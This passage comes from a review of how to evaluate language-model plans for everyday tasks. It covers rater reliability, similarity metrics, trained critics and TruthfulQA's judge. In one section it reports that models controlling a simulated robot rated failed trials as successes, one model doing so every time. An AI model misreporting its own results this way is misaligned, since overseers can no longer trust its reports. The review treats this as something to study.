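With three workers, the average can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so a plan needs two favourable answers out of three on completeness but only one on each of the other points. A plan can still count as valid when two workers say that the steps are in the wrong order, if the third answers "somewhat".

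Candidate C, which pours the water before boiling it, might benefit from this rule. It contains every step in the reference, so assume it passes on the other three points. If each worker independently has a 20% chance of overlooking the wrong order, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, so C would get the label "valid" about half the time. Requiring two favourable answers on ordering would reduce this to about 10%.

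A metric trained on the combined label would get a weak signal about order, even though the workers answered a separate question about it. It would be better to train on each of the four averages, or at least to apply a stricter rule to ordering.

### Asking raters to mark the fault

The clearest evidence on how to collect commonsense labels comes from ratings of single sentences. In *BOOST*, Tian, Zhang and Peng (2023) had language models write sentences from a given set of words, such as "open, hand, oyster, glove". Three workers rated how well each sentence agreed with common sense, from 1 to 4. When the workers also had to mark the part that made no sense, the rank correlation between their ratings rose from 0.56 to 0.67.

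Raters of plans could mark the faulty step in the same way. The annotators for *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* did something similar with recordings of people doing household tasks, labelling actions as redundant, contradictory or missing. The gain might be smaller for plans, because a missing step leaves nothing to mark. Brahman and colleagues had workers classify the errors in plans written under an extra condition, such as having no toothpaste, and missing steps were the most common error. A rating form for plans should therefore let raters insert a step as well as mark one.

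Asking raters about overall quality cannot replace asking them about common sense. Tian and colleagues compared 100 sentences from their system with ChatGPT's. Raters found ChatGPT's sentence more sensible in 53% of pairs and the system's in 30%, but overall they preferred the system's sentence in 47% of pairs and ChatGPT's in 28%. One rater complained that the more sensible sentences were "unimpressive". A plan for making tea hardly needs to be interesting, but raters asked for an overall score may still reward style.

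### Do people give plans the benefit of the doubt?

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, object to human ratings of everyday plans altogether. They argue that for tasks such as moving things around a kitchen, there is no accepted model of the world to check a plan against, so people "often give the benefit of doubt" to a plan that sounds plausible but cannot be executed.

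One study tested GPT-3 and BLOOM, two language models of the time, on Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which the goal is to stack coloured blocks in a given order. The prompt stated what each action requires and what it changes, and a program checked the resulting plan. Only about 3% of the plans were executable and reached the goal. This shows that the models planned badly, but not how many of the same plans human raters would have accepted.

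The "Go to bed" example supports the objection, but raters do not accept everything that sounds fluent. In *Structured, flexible, and robust*, Collins, Wong and colleagues (2022) had people and GPT-3 write plans for 28 goals, from cleaning dirty dishes to getting a sofa onto a roof. Other people scored the plans from 1 to 7 without knowing who had written them. They gave GPT-3's plans lower scores on average, and the gap grew when the instructions ruled out the most obvious objects. These raters saw ten human and ten machine plans for the same goal, which probably made faults easier to spot than in a study that shows one plan at a time.

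The main reply to Valmeekam and colleagues is that many goals have no checker. Collins and colleagues used a simulator, but only for stacking objects on a table. They explain that to simulate a ban on the usual objects, they would have had to model every other way to reach the goal. Chang and colleagues make the same point about filing taxes and replacing a kitchen tap. To reduce disputes, they rewrite each goal to be as specific as possible and list the resources in the reference plan, but they concede that deciding which failures are critical remains subjective.

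Formal checkers also depend on human judgement. In *VECSR*, Tudor, Arias and Gupta (2025) built a planner for VirtualHome that counts any plan as correct if it leaves the home in a set final state. They wrote rules for only ten tasks, partly because each one took so long, and point out that some constraints, such as not eating raw chicken, go beyond the physical ones VirtualHome specifies. A checker without that rule would always accept an otherwise correct dinner plan that serves raw chicken, whereas some human raters would probably object.

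### Human labels compared with execution

The direct test of the objection would be to give the same plans to raters and a simulator, then count how often raters pass a plan that fails in the simulator. *From Language to Action* (2026) made a similar count for language models controlling a simulated robot, comparing each model's assessment of its own success with the actual state of the simulation. Every model except Claude, which never failed, sometimes rated a failed trial a success, and DeepSeek V3.1 did so in every trial. These models were judging their own work, so the result is weak evidence about human raters.

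Raman and colleagues collected human ratings, and also ran each plan and scored it by the share of object properties in the home's final state that matched the result of a human-written plan. The average score varied little across the ten methods, from 94.2% to 96.3%, presumably because most objects in a home stay as they are whatever the plan. But the methods' order by this score was close to their order by rated correctness. Spearman's ρ between the two measures, calculated from the published averages, is 0.93 in VirtualHome and 0.78 for the robot.

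Executability alone is a much worse guide to whether raters will call a plan correct. SayCan, a planner that chooses only among actions possible in the current state, produced plans that were 100% executable, but raters called only 29% of them correct. Huang and colleagues' method scored 73% on executability and 38% on correctness.

The 0.93 agreement is encouraging, but it is at the system level, so it does not show how often raters passed individual plans that failed. Also, six of the ten methods are variants of CAPE. The final-state score compares each plan's result with that of a human-written plan, so it penalises a plan that reaches the goal another way and leaves the home in a different state.

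When raters and a simulator disagree about a single plan, the simulator may be wrong. In *Hierarchical Planning for Complex Tasks with Knowledge Graph-RAG and Symbolic Verification* (2025), the simulator could execute only about 95% of the actions even for tasks with correct plans. The paper attributes this partly to superfluous actions, which strain the simulator and raise its error rate.

Research plans provide the best evidence that raters are too generous. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), experts judged research ideas written by people and by AI, first as proposals and then after other researchers had carried them out. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reproduces the average scores for effectiveness:

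| Ideas written by | Score before execution | Score after execution |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| People | 4.83 | 4.78 |

After execution, the AI ideas' scores fell by 1.87 points and the human ideas' scores by 0.05. The two groups' scores were then not significantly different when each idea counted as one data point. The researchers who carried out the ideas changed only experimental details, about three per project, so the changes explain little of the drop. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* instead points to the reviewers, who had often assumed at the proposal stage that a method would work.

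Only the AI ideas' scores fell much, which is worrying for training a metric. If raters overestimated all plans equally, a metric trained on their labels would give scores that were too high but could still rank the plans correctly. A metric trained on the first set of scores in this case would have learned to score the AI ideas higher. The effect may be smaller for household plans, since most raters have done tasks like making tea and know what to expect, while nobody knows in advance how a new experiment will turn out.

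### How noisy labels limit measured correlation

Even if raters have no such bias, disagreement between them limits how well any metric can appear to perform. Let y be a plan's label and write it as

y = t + e,

where t is the average rating the plan would get from a very large number of people with the same instructions, and e is the error from using only a few of them. Assume that e is unrelated to t and to the metric's score m. The reliability R of the labels is the share of their variance that comes from t:

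R = Var(t) / Var(y).

Because e is unrelated to m, the covariance of m with y equals its covariance with t. Writing σ for a standard deviation, Pearson's correlation between the metric and the labels is therefore

r(m, y) = Cov(m, t) / (σₘ σᵧ) = r(m, t) × σₜ/σᵧ = r(m, t) × √R.

Because r(m, t) cannot exceed 1, the measured correlation cannot exceed √R. If the reliability R is 0.5, the ceiling is √0.5, or about 0.71, so even a metric that predicted t perfectly would have a measured correlation with human judgement of only 0.71. A metric with a measured correlation of 0.60 would have a correlation with t of 0.60/0.71, or about 0.85.

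To estimate R, a researcher can correlate the ratings of two people who rated the same plans. They share t but not e, so if they are equally noisy, the correlation between them equals R. Averaging k raters reduces the error and raises the reliability to

R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R),

which is known as the Spearman–Brown formula. The table applies it to agreement figures from the studies above. Kappa and rank correlation are only approximations to R, so these ceilings are rough.

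| Reliability of one rater | Ceiling with one rater | Average of three | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 (lowest κ in VirtualHome, Raman and colleagues) | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 0.50 (worked example) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 0.56 (sentences, no marking, Tian and colleagues) | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 0.67 (sentences, fault marked, Tian and colleagues) | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Going from one rater to three helps more than having raters mark the fault, though it triples the cost. The ceiling applies to the test labels. Errors in the training labels tend to cancel out over many plans, so a developer with a fixed budget could use one rater per training plan and save the extra raters for the test set. The formula applies only when the label is the average of the raters' answers. A majority vote discards the difference between a 3–2 split and a unanimous panel, which usually lowers reliability.

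Reliable labels can still be wrong. If all ten raters pass "Go to bed", the mistake is part of t, and their agreement does not reveal it. The √R limit can fail when the same few people label both the training and the test plans. A metric can then learn their personal habits, which makes m related to e, and its measured correlation will be higher than it would be with other raters. Having different people label the test plans avoids this.

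## Correlation studies: untrained similarity metrics against human ratings of plans

A developer will want to know how well an untrained metric agrees with human raters before paying for labels to train one. Studies from 2022 and 2023 measured this agreement on everyday plans and found correlations far below the maximum that rater noise allows.

### Item-level correlations from 2022 and 2023

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Planning with Commonsense Prompting*, tested planners on household tasks from VirtualHome and how-to topics from WikiHow. Three raters scored each plan from 1 to 5 for coverage and for order. The team correlated these ratings, plan by plan, with metrics that compare a plan with a human-written reference. One of these metrics, word mover's distance, represents each word as an embedding and measures how far the words of one text must move to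 match those of the other.

Brahman and colleagues made a similar check of BLEU, using goals from ProScript, a collection of everyday plans written by people.

| Study | Metric | What raters scored | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | BLEU, per plan | Coverage | 0.164 |
| 2022 | ROUGE | Coverage | 0.211 |
| 2022 | BERTScore | Coverage | 0.233 |
| 2022 | Word mover's distance | Order | 0.323 |
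| 2023 | BLEU | Coverage | 0.077 |
| 2023 | BLEU | Order | 0.059 |
| 2023 | BLEU | Overall quality | 0.056 |

Squaring r gives the share of the variation in ratings that a linear relation with the metric accounts for, which is about 10% for the highest correlation and 0.3% for the lowest. Disagreement between raters explains little of the shortfall. Even if one rater's reliability was only 0.33, the lowest value in the table of ceilings above, the average of three raters would allow a correlation of up to 0.77. Dividing by 0.77 to correct for disagreement raises BERTScore's correlation from 0.233 to only 0.30. Lu and colleagues concluded that human evaluation was "still irreplaceable" for such plans.

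The 0.323 for order is odd, because word mover's distance ignores word order. Candidate C, which pours the water before boiling it, has the same words as the reference, so its distance is zero, the best possible score. The rating question may explain the figure, because Lu and colleagues defined order partly by which plan covers more of the necessary steps, which is close to their definition of coverage. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the metric can detect steps in the wrong order.

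These correlations are mainly of historical interest because the plans came from models such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and BART. One GPT-2 plan for taking care of a pet included the step "Scroll to the end of the text file". Almost any metric can detect such errors, but current planners rarely make them, so there is little reason to expect higher correlations on their plans.

Researchers still use these metrics. *X-Planner* (September 2026), a robot-planning study, used BERTScore to compare four models' predictions of the next two steps with reference annotations. The scores ranged only from 0.885 to 0.911, and the paper warns against reading them as success rates. *LLaPa* (2025) reports the longest common subsequence with a human-written plan, and *GaLa* (2026) also scores how similar the sequence of actions is to a reference. Both report correctness separately.

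### Averages over whole planners

Untrained metrics do better at ranking planners, at least when the planners resemble one another. Lu and colleagues tested nine planners, which combined three language models with three methods. Spearman's ρ between average BERTScore and average rated coverage, calculated from the published tables, is 0.58 on the household tasks and 0.91 on WikiHow. For ROUGE it is 0.83 and 0.53. Which metric does better therefore depends on the set of tasks, though nine planners are too few to support a strong conclusion.

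Brahman and colleagues published averages for 16 planners, 12 of which are versions of their own system. The other four are Curie, a smaller GPT-3 model that was the teacher model for their system; CoCoGen, a code-writing model; and two set-ups of Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model.

| Metric | ρ with rated quality, without Davinci (14 planners) | ρ with Davinci (16 planners) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.71 | 0.19 |
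| BERTScore | 0.89 | 0.30 |

Raters gave the two Davinci set-ups the highest scores, 4.84 out of 5 without example plans in the prompt and 4.90 with a few. But the set-up without examples had the lowest BLEU of any planner, 4.98 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the lowest BERTScore. Differences in wording from the reference plans probably explain much of this mismatch, since adding examples roughly doubled Davinci's BLEU to 10.27 but raised its rating by only 0.06.

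Raters also preferred Davinci's plans to the human-written ones, which averaged 4.57. A similarity metric gives its top score to a copy of the reference, so it cannot show that a plan is better than the reference. A developer choosing a planner by BLEU would have rejected the two that raters liked best.

### Why a failing plan can outscore a working one

Most goals have many valid plans, and a reference contains only one. The tea example shows how much this matters. Candidate B, the microwave plan, shares 11 of its 25 words with the 32-word reference, so its ROUGE-1 F-score, which combines precision and recall, is 2 × 11/(25 + 32) = 0.39. C has the same 32 words as the reference and scores 1. BLEU uses the precision for sequences of one, two, three and four words. For C this gives

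BLEU = (32/32 × 28/31 × 24/30 × 20/29)^(1/4) = 0.84.

B shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so its BLEU score is zero unless the program adds a small correction for missing matches.

| Metric | B (works) | C (fails) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, single words | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| ROUGE-2, two-word sequences | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| ROUGE-L, longest common subsequence | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| BLEU | 0.00 | 0.84 |

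B would benefit from more reference plans. Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, call comparison with a single plan overly strict and use the closest of five instead. But their problems are formally defined, so a program can produce as many valid plans as they want. For making tea, people have to write each plan, and they make mistakes. In ALFRED, a set of household tasks in a simulator, one reference plan for putting hot bread in the refrigerator includes the step "put the knife in the microwave".

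The metrics are also weak at detecting steps in the wrong order. Moving a step changes only the word sequences that cross the boundaries where it was removed and where it was inserted. In C, this affects 3 of the 31 two-word sequences. In a 300-word plan, the same mistake would affect 3 of 299, so the penalty shrinks as plans get longer, even though the mistake is just as serious.

Penalising every change of order would be wrong too. For *TaskLAMA*, Yuan, Kazemi and colleagues (2024) had people write the steps for 1,612 tasks and mark which steps must come before others. In their plan for mayonnaise, four of the nine steps (adding mustard, salt, pepper and oil) can be done in any order, so the plan has 24 valid orderings.

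A single word can decide whether a plan works. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Grounded Planning for Embodied Tasks with Language Models*, point out that a robot told to turn left instead of right ends up somewhere else. They add that BERTScore does not solve this problem, because the embeddings of "left" and "right" are very similar. In the tea plan, changing "Wait three minutes" to "Wait three hours" leaves 31 of 32 words and 29 of 31 two-word sequences intact. The changed plan produces cold, bitter tea but has a higher ROUGE-2 score than C.

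Padding a plan with repeated steps can also raise its score. Yuan and colleagues found this problem in an existing precision measure, which averages each generated step's similarity to its closest reference step. Suppose the reference and the plan have two steps each. One step of the plan has a similarity of 0.6 to a reference step, and the other matches nothing. Precision is (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3. If the planner repeats its good step in slightly different words, precision rises to (0.6 + 0.6 + 0)/3 = 0.4, and recall stays at 0.3. The team saw the same effect in its experiments, where merging several generated plans without removing duplicates raised both precision and recall.

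Yuan and colleagues solve this by letting each reference step match only one generated step. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for such pairings, finds the pairs with the highest total similarity. This lowers the padded plan's precision to 0.6/3 = 0.2. Because one person may write "add salt and pepper" where another writes two steps, they also report a looser version that allows one step to match two.

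One-to-one matching removes the reward for duplicates, but the score still isn't meaningful on its own. As a baseline, the team replaced each plan with the task's name repeated several times. This text contained no steps, yet it scored 34.6 out of 100, against 40.1 for a language model that had seen a few examples. ROUGE-2 separated the two much better, with 1.7 for the baseline and 10.0 for the model.

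### Metrics that compare plans step by step

The Key Action Score (KAS) of Lin and colleagues addresses order and single-word errors. It compares step 1 of the candidate with step 1 of the reference, step 2 with step 2, and so on. For each step i, a program extracts the key action phrases from both texts and computes

KASᵢ = (phrases of candidate step i that also occur in reference step i) / (all phrases of candidate step i).

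The plan's score is the average of its step scores. Hand-written rules treat "turn to the left" and "turn left" as the same phrase, but "turn right" as a different one. The program cuts the extra steps from a candidate that has too many and repeats the last step of a candidate that has too few.

Matching by position makes KAS very sensitive to an added or missing step. Brienza, Argenziano and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent Planning using Visual Language Models*, also object that it penalises harmless changes of order. In their example of getting dressed, the reference plan is to put on both socks and then both shoes, while the candidate plan is to put the sock and shoe on the right foot before starting on the left. The candidate scores 0.33. In their tests, KAS returned no score for 27 of 30 plans from one planner, which they attribute to differences in length.

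Their own metric, PG2S, ignores the order of steps. For each reference step, it finds the most similar unused candidate step and counts a match if the similarity is above a threshold. It does this once with embeddings of whole sentences and once with the main verbs and nouns, then averages the two shares of matched steps. PG2S gives the socks-and-shoes plan a score of 0.83.

Brienza and colleagues tested PG2S by replacing objects in six generated plans, for example turning a laptop into bread and a pen into a knife. The average PG2S score fell from 0.49 to 0.06, while KAS fell from 0.19 to 0.12. PG2S is much better at detecting wrong objects. But it ignores order, so a plan that puts on shoes before socks would score as well as one that does the reverse. PG2S also divides only by the number of reference steps, so unnecessary steps don't lower the score.

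Pourasghari, Sadidpour and Roustaei (2026), in *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark*, address both problems. Their metric, PGOS-FA, scores plans for carrying out a Persian instruction in a photographed home or office. It pairs steps one to one, as PG2S does, but uses the similarity s of each pair directly instead of applying a threshold. With m steps in the reference and n in the candidate,

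content = Σs / max(m, n),
order = (τ + 1)/2,
score = 0.7 × content + 0.3 × order.

Here τ is Kendall's rank correlation between the positions of the paired steps in the two plans. The metric computes this score with two kinds of similarity and averages the results. Dividing by the longer plan's length penalises padding, and the order term penalises rearrangement.

The next table applies the formulas to plans for making tea, assuming for simplicity that identical steps match perfectly and different steps don't match at all. The "tea bag first" plan is the harmless reordering described earlier, which puts the tea bag in the cup before filling the kettle.

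| Plan | Does it work? | KAS | PG2S | PGOS-FA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, pours before boiling | No | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Tea bag first | Yes | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| D, never fills the kettle | Probably, for a person | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Reference plus six unneeded steps | Yes, wastefully | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

None of the metrics can distinguish C from the harmless reordering, because both plans differ from the reference by the same amount. The water must be boiled before it is poured, while the tea bag can go in at any time before pouring, but the reference does not record this. References like those in *TaskLAMA*, which do record such dependencies, would let a metric make the distinction. But Yuan and colleagues' annotators needed an average of 19 minutes per task to mark the dependencies, on top of the 15 minutes for writing the steps.

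PGOS-FA's order term works as intended but has little weight. When Pourasghari and colleagues randomly shuffled the steps within each of 233 reference plans of at least three steps, the order term fell from 1 to an average of 0.53. Since the term makes up only 30% of the score, a shuffled plan whose steps all match perfectly would still score about 0.86. By comparison, plans from the best set-up in the study averaged 0.52 on the test set.

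The penalty for padding can also lower the scores of plans that add useful detail. In an example from Brienza and colleagues, the reference plan for cooling a tomato has six steps. The generated plan has twelve, partly because it treats opening the refrigerator, putting the tomato in and closing the door as separate steps. Under PGOS-FA, the content term for such a plan cannot exceed 0.5.

All three metrics also give every step the same weight, although some steps matter more than others. One of Pourasghari and colleagues' reference plans begins by turning over an upside-down bowl. A planner omitted this step, so its plan pours jam into the bowl while it is still upside down. A step-matching metric penalizes that omission as much as forgetting to take out the tea bag. Lin and colleagues tried giving early steps more weight because early mistakes are hard to recover from. Scores generally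 fell because planners did best on the last step, which was the easiest. For example, when the goal is to place a sponge in the sink, the last step just repeats the goal.

None of this raises B's score much either. B may get some credit for synonyms and similar verbs, but a microwave plan has no steps that correspond to filling and boiling a kettle.

### A higher correlation for a different question

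In October 2026, Pourasghari and colleagues compared PGOS-FA with human ratings of 79 plans drawn from the outputs of three planner set-ups. Three raters scored each plan from 1 to 5 without knowing which set-up had produced it or how the automatic methods had scored it. The raters' average score correlated with PGOS-FA at r = 0.679, and with the yes-or-no verdicts of a prompted judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, at r = 0.584.

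The 0.679 is not comparable with the best figure from 2022, which was less than half as high, because the raters in the new study scored how well each plan agreed with the reference plan, not whether it would achieve the goal. A rater judging agreement with the reference would give the microwave plan a low mark, as would PGOS-FA, and the study would count this as agreement between the rater and the metric. The design therefore favours similarity metrics, and the result is weak evidence of how well PGOS-FA would predict correctness labels. Pourasghari and colleagues note that the metric measures agreement with one reference rather than absolute quality. They found that one of the lowest-scoring plans was arguably reasonable but used a different object from the reference.

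The comparison with the prompted judge is also uneven, because the judge decided whether a plan was correct while the raters assessed agreement. The judge could also answer only yes or no, which limits its correlation with a five-point scale. On the full test set, it passed 21% to 28% of the plans from each set-up. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, a judge that passed exactly the best-rated quarter would reach a correlation of only about 0.73.

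The sampling also makes PGOS-FA's lead over the judge less certain. The team chose the 79 plans to cover the full range of PGOS-FA's scores, which guaranteed a good spread for that metric but not for the judge. With 79 plans, the 95% confidence interval around PGOS-FA's correlation of 0.679 runs from about 0.54 to 0.78, which includes the judge's 0.584.

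## Training experiments: labels, model size and training-set size

No published study appears to have fine-tuned BLEURT on correctness or commonsense labels of plans. In the closest experiment, Brahman and colleagues trained a network similar to BLEURT on plan labels but gave it no reference plans. Other researchers compared BLEURT with a model trained on human labels, but for short answers to questions. The experiments on model size and number of labels evaluated translations and descriptions of data rather than plans.

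### A critic trained on 13,000 plan labels

Brahman and colleagues' plan critic differs from a fine-tuned BLEURT more in its input than in its design. The critic is a RoBERTa-Large model with 24 layers, as many as the larger of the two original BLEURT versions, but it takes a goal as input instead of a reference and was not first trained on synthetic data. They tried three batch sizes and four learning rates, and got the lowest validation loss with a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 0.000001. Pu and colleagues had found the same rate best for a 32-layer metric, so it is a sensible first rate to try for a plan metric.

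The team set the critic's confidence threshold for accepting plans at 0.65. A higher threshold raises precision (the share of accepted plans that are valid) but lowers recall (the share of valid plans that the critic accepts). At 0.65, the critic accepted 57,794 of 140,000 plans (41.3%) with a precision of 74%, so about 15,000 of the accepted plans were invalid.

Precision alone does not show how good the critic is, because a filter that kept plans at random would have a precision equal to the base rate b, the share of valid plans in the pool. The valid plans that the critic kept make up 0.74 × 0.413 = 0.305 of the pool, and the invalid ones 0.107. This gives

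recall = 0.305 / b,
accuracy = 0.305 + (1 − b − 0.107) = 1.198 − b.

If half of the pool was valid, the critic kept 61% of the valid plans and judged 70% of all plans correctly. If 40% was valid, it kept 76% of the valid plans and judged 80% of all plans correctly. The team wanted a clean dataset and could accept losing valid plans. A developer measuring how often a planner succeeds would probably choose a lower threshold.

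The filtered plans made good training data. Brahman and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on them, and raters scored the plans of the 3-billion and 11-billion-parameter models at 3.83 and 4.03 out of 5 for overall quality. Curie, which had generated the training plans, scored 3.75. A model trained on another model's output seldom outperforms it, so the filter probably helped, but measuring how much would require a model trained on the unfiltered plans. In another test, on goals from ProScript, a model trained on the filtered plans scored 4.73 and one trained on ProScript's human-written plans scored 4.51, though the filtered set was also about 11 times larger.

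A second critic from the same project is more like BLEURT because it reads two plans. Its input is a goal, an ordinary plan, a condition such as having no sharp tool, and a version of the plan revised to meet the condition. The team trained it on 10,500 human judgements of whether the revised plan had every step needed to reach the goal under that condition. Fine-tuning a network of this size on pairs of plans is therefore practical. However, the condition may rule out the ordinary plan, so that plan is not a reference in the usual sense, and a revised plan that stays very close to it may be wrong.

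### Training on artificial mistakes

Brahman and colleagues also trained a step verifier, which reads the goal, the steps so far and a possible next step, and scores whether that step is valid. Its training required no ratings. The team built 47,000 examples from 3,000 human-written plans, using the plans' real steps as valid examples and making invalid ones by changing the order of steps, repeating a step or skipping ahead.

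While a planner was writing, the verifier helped choose among its possible next steps. Human ratings of the finished plans rose in every comparison:

| Planner | Overall quality without the verifier | With the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 770 million parameters | 3.17 | 4.28 |
| 3 billion | 3.83 | 4.35 |
| 11 billion | 4.03 | 4.39 |

These artificial mistakes resemble candidates C and D from the tea example much more than BLEURT's synthetic pairs do. But the method could label a harmless reordering, such as swapping the salt and the pepper in the mayonnaise plan, as a mistake.

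The gains were smaller on household tasks in the VirtualHome simulator, where the team fine-tuned both the planner and the verifier on human-written plans. The verifier raised executability from 76% to 94%, but correctness, as judged by raters, rose only from 41% to 44%, or about two more tasks out of 88. Learning to avoid misplaced and missing steps evidently improved executability more than it improved the ratings.

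A developer could use the same kind of artificial mistakes to prepare BLEURT for plans before fine-tuning it on human labels. Some evidence from translation suggests that choosing the mistakes well helps more than having many examples. *MISMATCH* (2023) describes a metric that learned to recognise types of error from about 160,000 synthetic examples. This metric had a higher Kendall's τ than BLEURT for every language pair in the 2018 and 2019 translation tests, although BLEURT's synthetic stage started from 1.8 million Wikipedia segments. The new metric also received the scores of existing automatic metrics as input, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the synthetic examples.

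### BLEURT and a trained judge on TruthfulQA

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) compared BLEURT with a much larger model that they had trained on human labels. Their benchmark contains 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. Each question has several true and several false reference answers. The question corresponds to a plan's goal and the answer to the plan, although most answers are a single sentence.

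The team used BLEURT without training it on their labels. For an answer a, they found the closest true reference t and the closest false reference f, and computed

score(a) = maxₜ BLEURT(t, a) − max_f BLEURT(f, a).

A positive score means the answer is more similar to a true reference than to any false one. For example, an answer that scores 0.3 against the closest true reference and 0.8 against the closest false one (invented figures) has a difference of −0.5 and counts as false. They also calculated this difference with ROUGE-1.

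The trained model, GPT-judge, is a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. It classifies an answer as true or false given only the question and the answer, without any reference answers. Its training set had about 22,400 examples, made up of 6,900 reference answers and 15,500 generated answers that the team had labelled.

To test GPT-judge on new models, the team divided the models into four families and evaluated it on each family after training it only on the other three. They also tested it on a person's answers to 250 of the questions, with no such answers in its training set. The table gives the percentage of answers on which each method matched the human label. The last row is the average over all 19 combinations of model and prompt.

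| Who wrote the answers | Calling everything false | ROUGE-1 | BLEURT | GPT-judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, standard prompt | 79.6 | 89.0 | 90.8 | 96.2 |
| GPT-3 175B, "helpful" prompt | 41.9 | 91.9 | 94.1 | 95.1 |
| GPT-3 175B, "harmful" prompt | 87.5 | 84.8 | 82.3 | 93.6 |
| GPT-3 175B, "long-form" prompt | 64.3 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 79.8 |
| UnifiedQA 2.8B | 46.1 | 68.1 | 70.5 | 91.1 |
| A person | 6.0 | 71.7 | 72.1 | 89.5 |
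| Average of the 19 | 61.7 | 72.1 | 73.7 | 89.9 |

BLEURT was on average only 1.6 percentage points better than counting shared words, and 16 points worse than GPT-judge. With the "harmful" prompt, which encouraged false answers, BLEURT did worse than a metric that labels every answer false. It came close to GPT-judge only with the "helpful" prompt, which produced many answers like "No comment". The benchmark counts these as true, and they are probably easy for any method to recognise.

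Because 94% of the person's answers were true, calling all of them true would have been more accurate than either BLEURT or GPT-judge. GPT-judge got about 26 of the 250 answers wrong. Only 15 of the 250 were false, so it must have rejected at least 11 true answers.

BLEURT also did poorly on another benchmark. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) used it to judge answers to factual questions, again without training on the labels and with a threshold of 0.2. It did better than BERTScore on most datasets but much worse than GPT-3.5 or a search for the reference answer in the text. The search works so well because those answers are often a name or a date, so it would be of little use for plans.

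### How much of the gap comes from the labels?

GPT-judge had several advantages over BLEURT. It was much larger, was trained on truth labels, and took the question as input. Every question also appeared in its training data, with an average of 27 labelled answers per question in the full training set.

Model size seems to explain little of the gap. Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned another 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, the same size as GPT-judge, to predict whether two answers to a question mean the same thing, and used it in place of BLEURT. Its average accuracy was 72.6%, slightly below BLEURT's 73.7%. It was clearly better only on the person's answers, with 81.0% against 72.1%.

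Reading the question probably explains little of the gap either, since adding the question raised the accuracy of Bulian and colleagues' model by only 1.4 points. But their models also saw a reference answer, which often makes the question clear, so GPT-judge may have depended more on the question.

Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the labels or from having seen the same questions before, and the experiment cannot separate the two. If ten models repeat the myth about coughing and heart attacks, GPT-judge can learn that this answer is false and recognise it when an eleventh model gives it, but may learn very little about truth in general.

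Whether this matters depends on what the metric is for. A developer who evaluates each new planner on the same 300 goals can label plans for all of them in advance, so the metric only has to work for new planners. The held-out-family test fits that situation well, but matching GPT-judge's 27 examples per question would take about 8,100 labelled plans, compared with 1,800 in the earlier example with six planners. A developer who wants to filter plans for any goal a user types in needs a test on new goals, which *TruthfulQA* does not provide.

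GPT-judge also estimated averages far more accurately than single labels. For each of the 19 combinations, Lin, Hilton and Evans report the percentage of answers labelled true by people and by GPT-judge. The two percentages differ by 1.6 percentage points on average. GPT-judge got about one answer in ten wrong, but its errors in the two directions mostly cancelled out. It also ranked the models within each family in the same order as the human labels did.

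The team labelled both the training and the test answers, so the 90% figure measures how well GPT-judge learned their standards. Outsiders might have agreed with GPT-judge less often. The team asked an outside researcher to pick the true answer from one true and one false reference answer for each of 100 questions, and the researcher disagreed with them on 7%. The team suspected that some of these disagreements were the researcher's mistakes.

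### Long answers

GPT-judge's lowest accuracy, 79.8%, was on GPT-3's long-form answers. Lin, Hilton and Evans found that it did poorly on answers of several sentences, which were rare in its training set. It tended to misjudge answers that contained qualifications, extra detail or a mixture of true and false statements. For example, it marked as false an answer that named the monster as the largest animal in Loch Ness, then said this was a joke and gave the Atlantic salmon instead.

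The team trained a second model in the same way to predict whether an answer was informative. This model was strongly biased towards labelling long answers informative. Its accuracy on the long-form answers was 86.2%, below the 87.0% it would have scored by labelling every answer informative.

The same problem could affect plans, which nearly always have several sentences. A plan can also contain nine good steps and one that ruins it, like the mixed answers that were hard for GPT-judge. Length might be less of a problem for a metric trained on plans, since long texts would be common in its training set. But if most of the training plans have five steps, the developer should check accuracy separately on plans with fifteen.

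### Using failed plans as references

*TruthfulQA*'s scoring method could help score plans even without any training. It needs references known to be wrong, and a developer who collects correctness labels already has these, because every plan that raters reject can serve as one.

Suppose the original tea plan is the true reference and candidate C, which pours the water before boiling it, is the false one. The table counts the two-word sequences that three other plans share with each reference. The first plan is the harmless reordering that starts with the tea bag. The second also starts with the tea bag, but pours the water before boiling it, as C does.

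| Plan | Does it work? | Shared with the reference | Shared with C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea bag first | Yes | 29 | 27 | +2 |
| Tea bag first, pours before boiling | No | 27 | 29 | −2 |
| B, the microwave plan | Yes | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Even this crude measure scores the first two correctly, because the false reference shows which change of order matters. None of the step-matching metrics described earlier could distinguish C from the harmless reordering. The method cannot judge B, because B is equally unlike both references. It would also miss a new mistake in a plan that otherwise follows the good reference, such as steeping the tea for three hours. Nobody seems to have tested this kind of scoring on real plans.

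### Model size on translation

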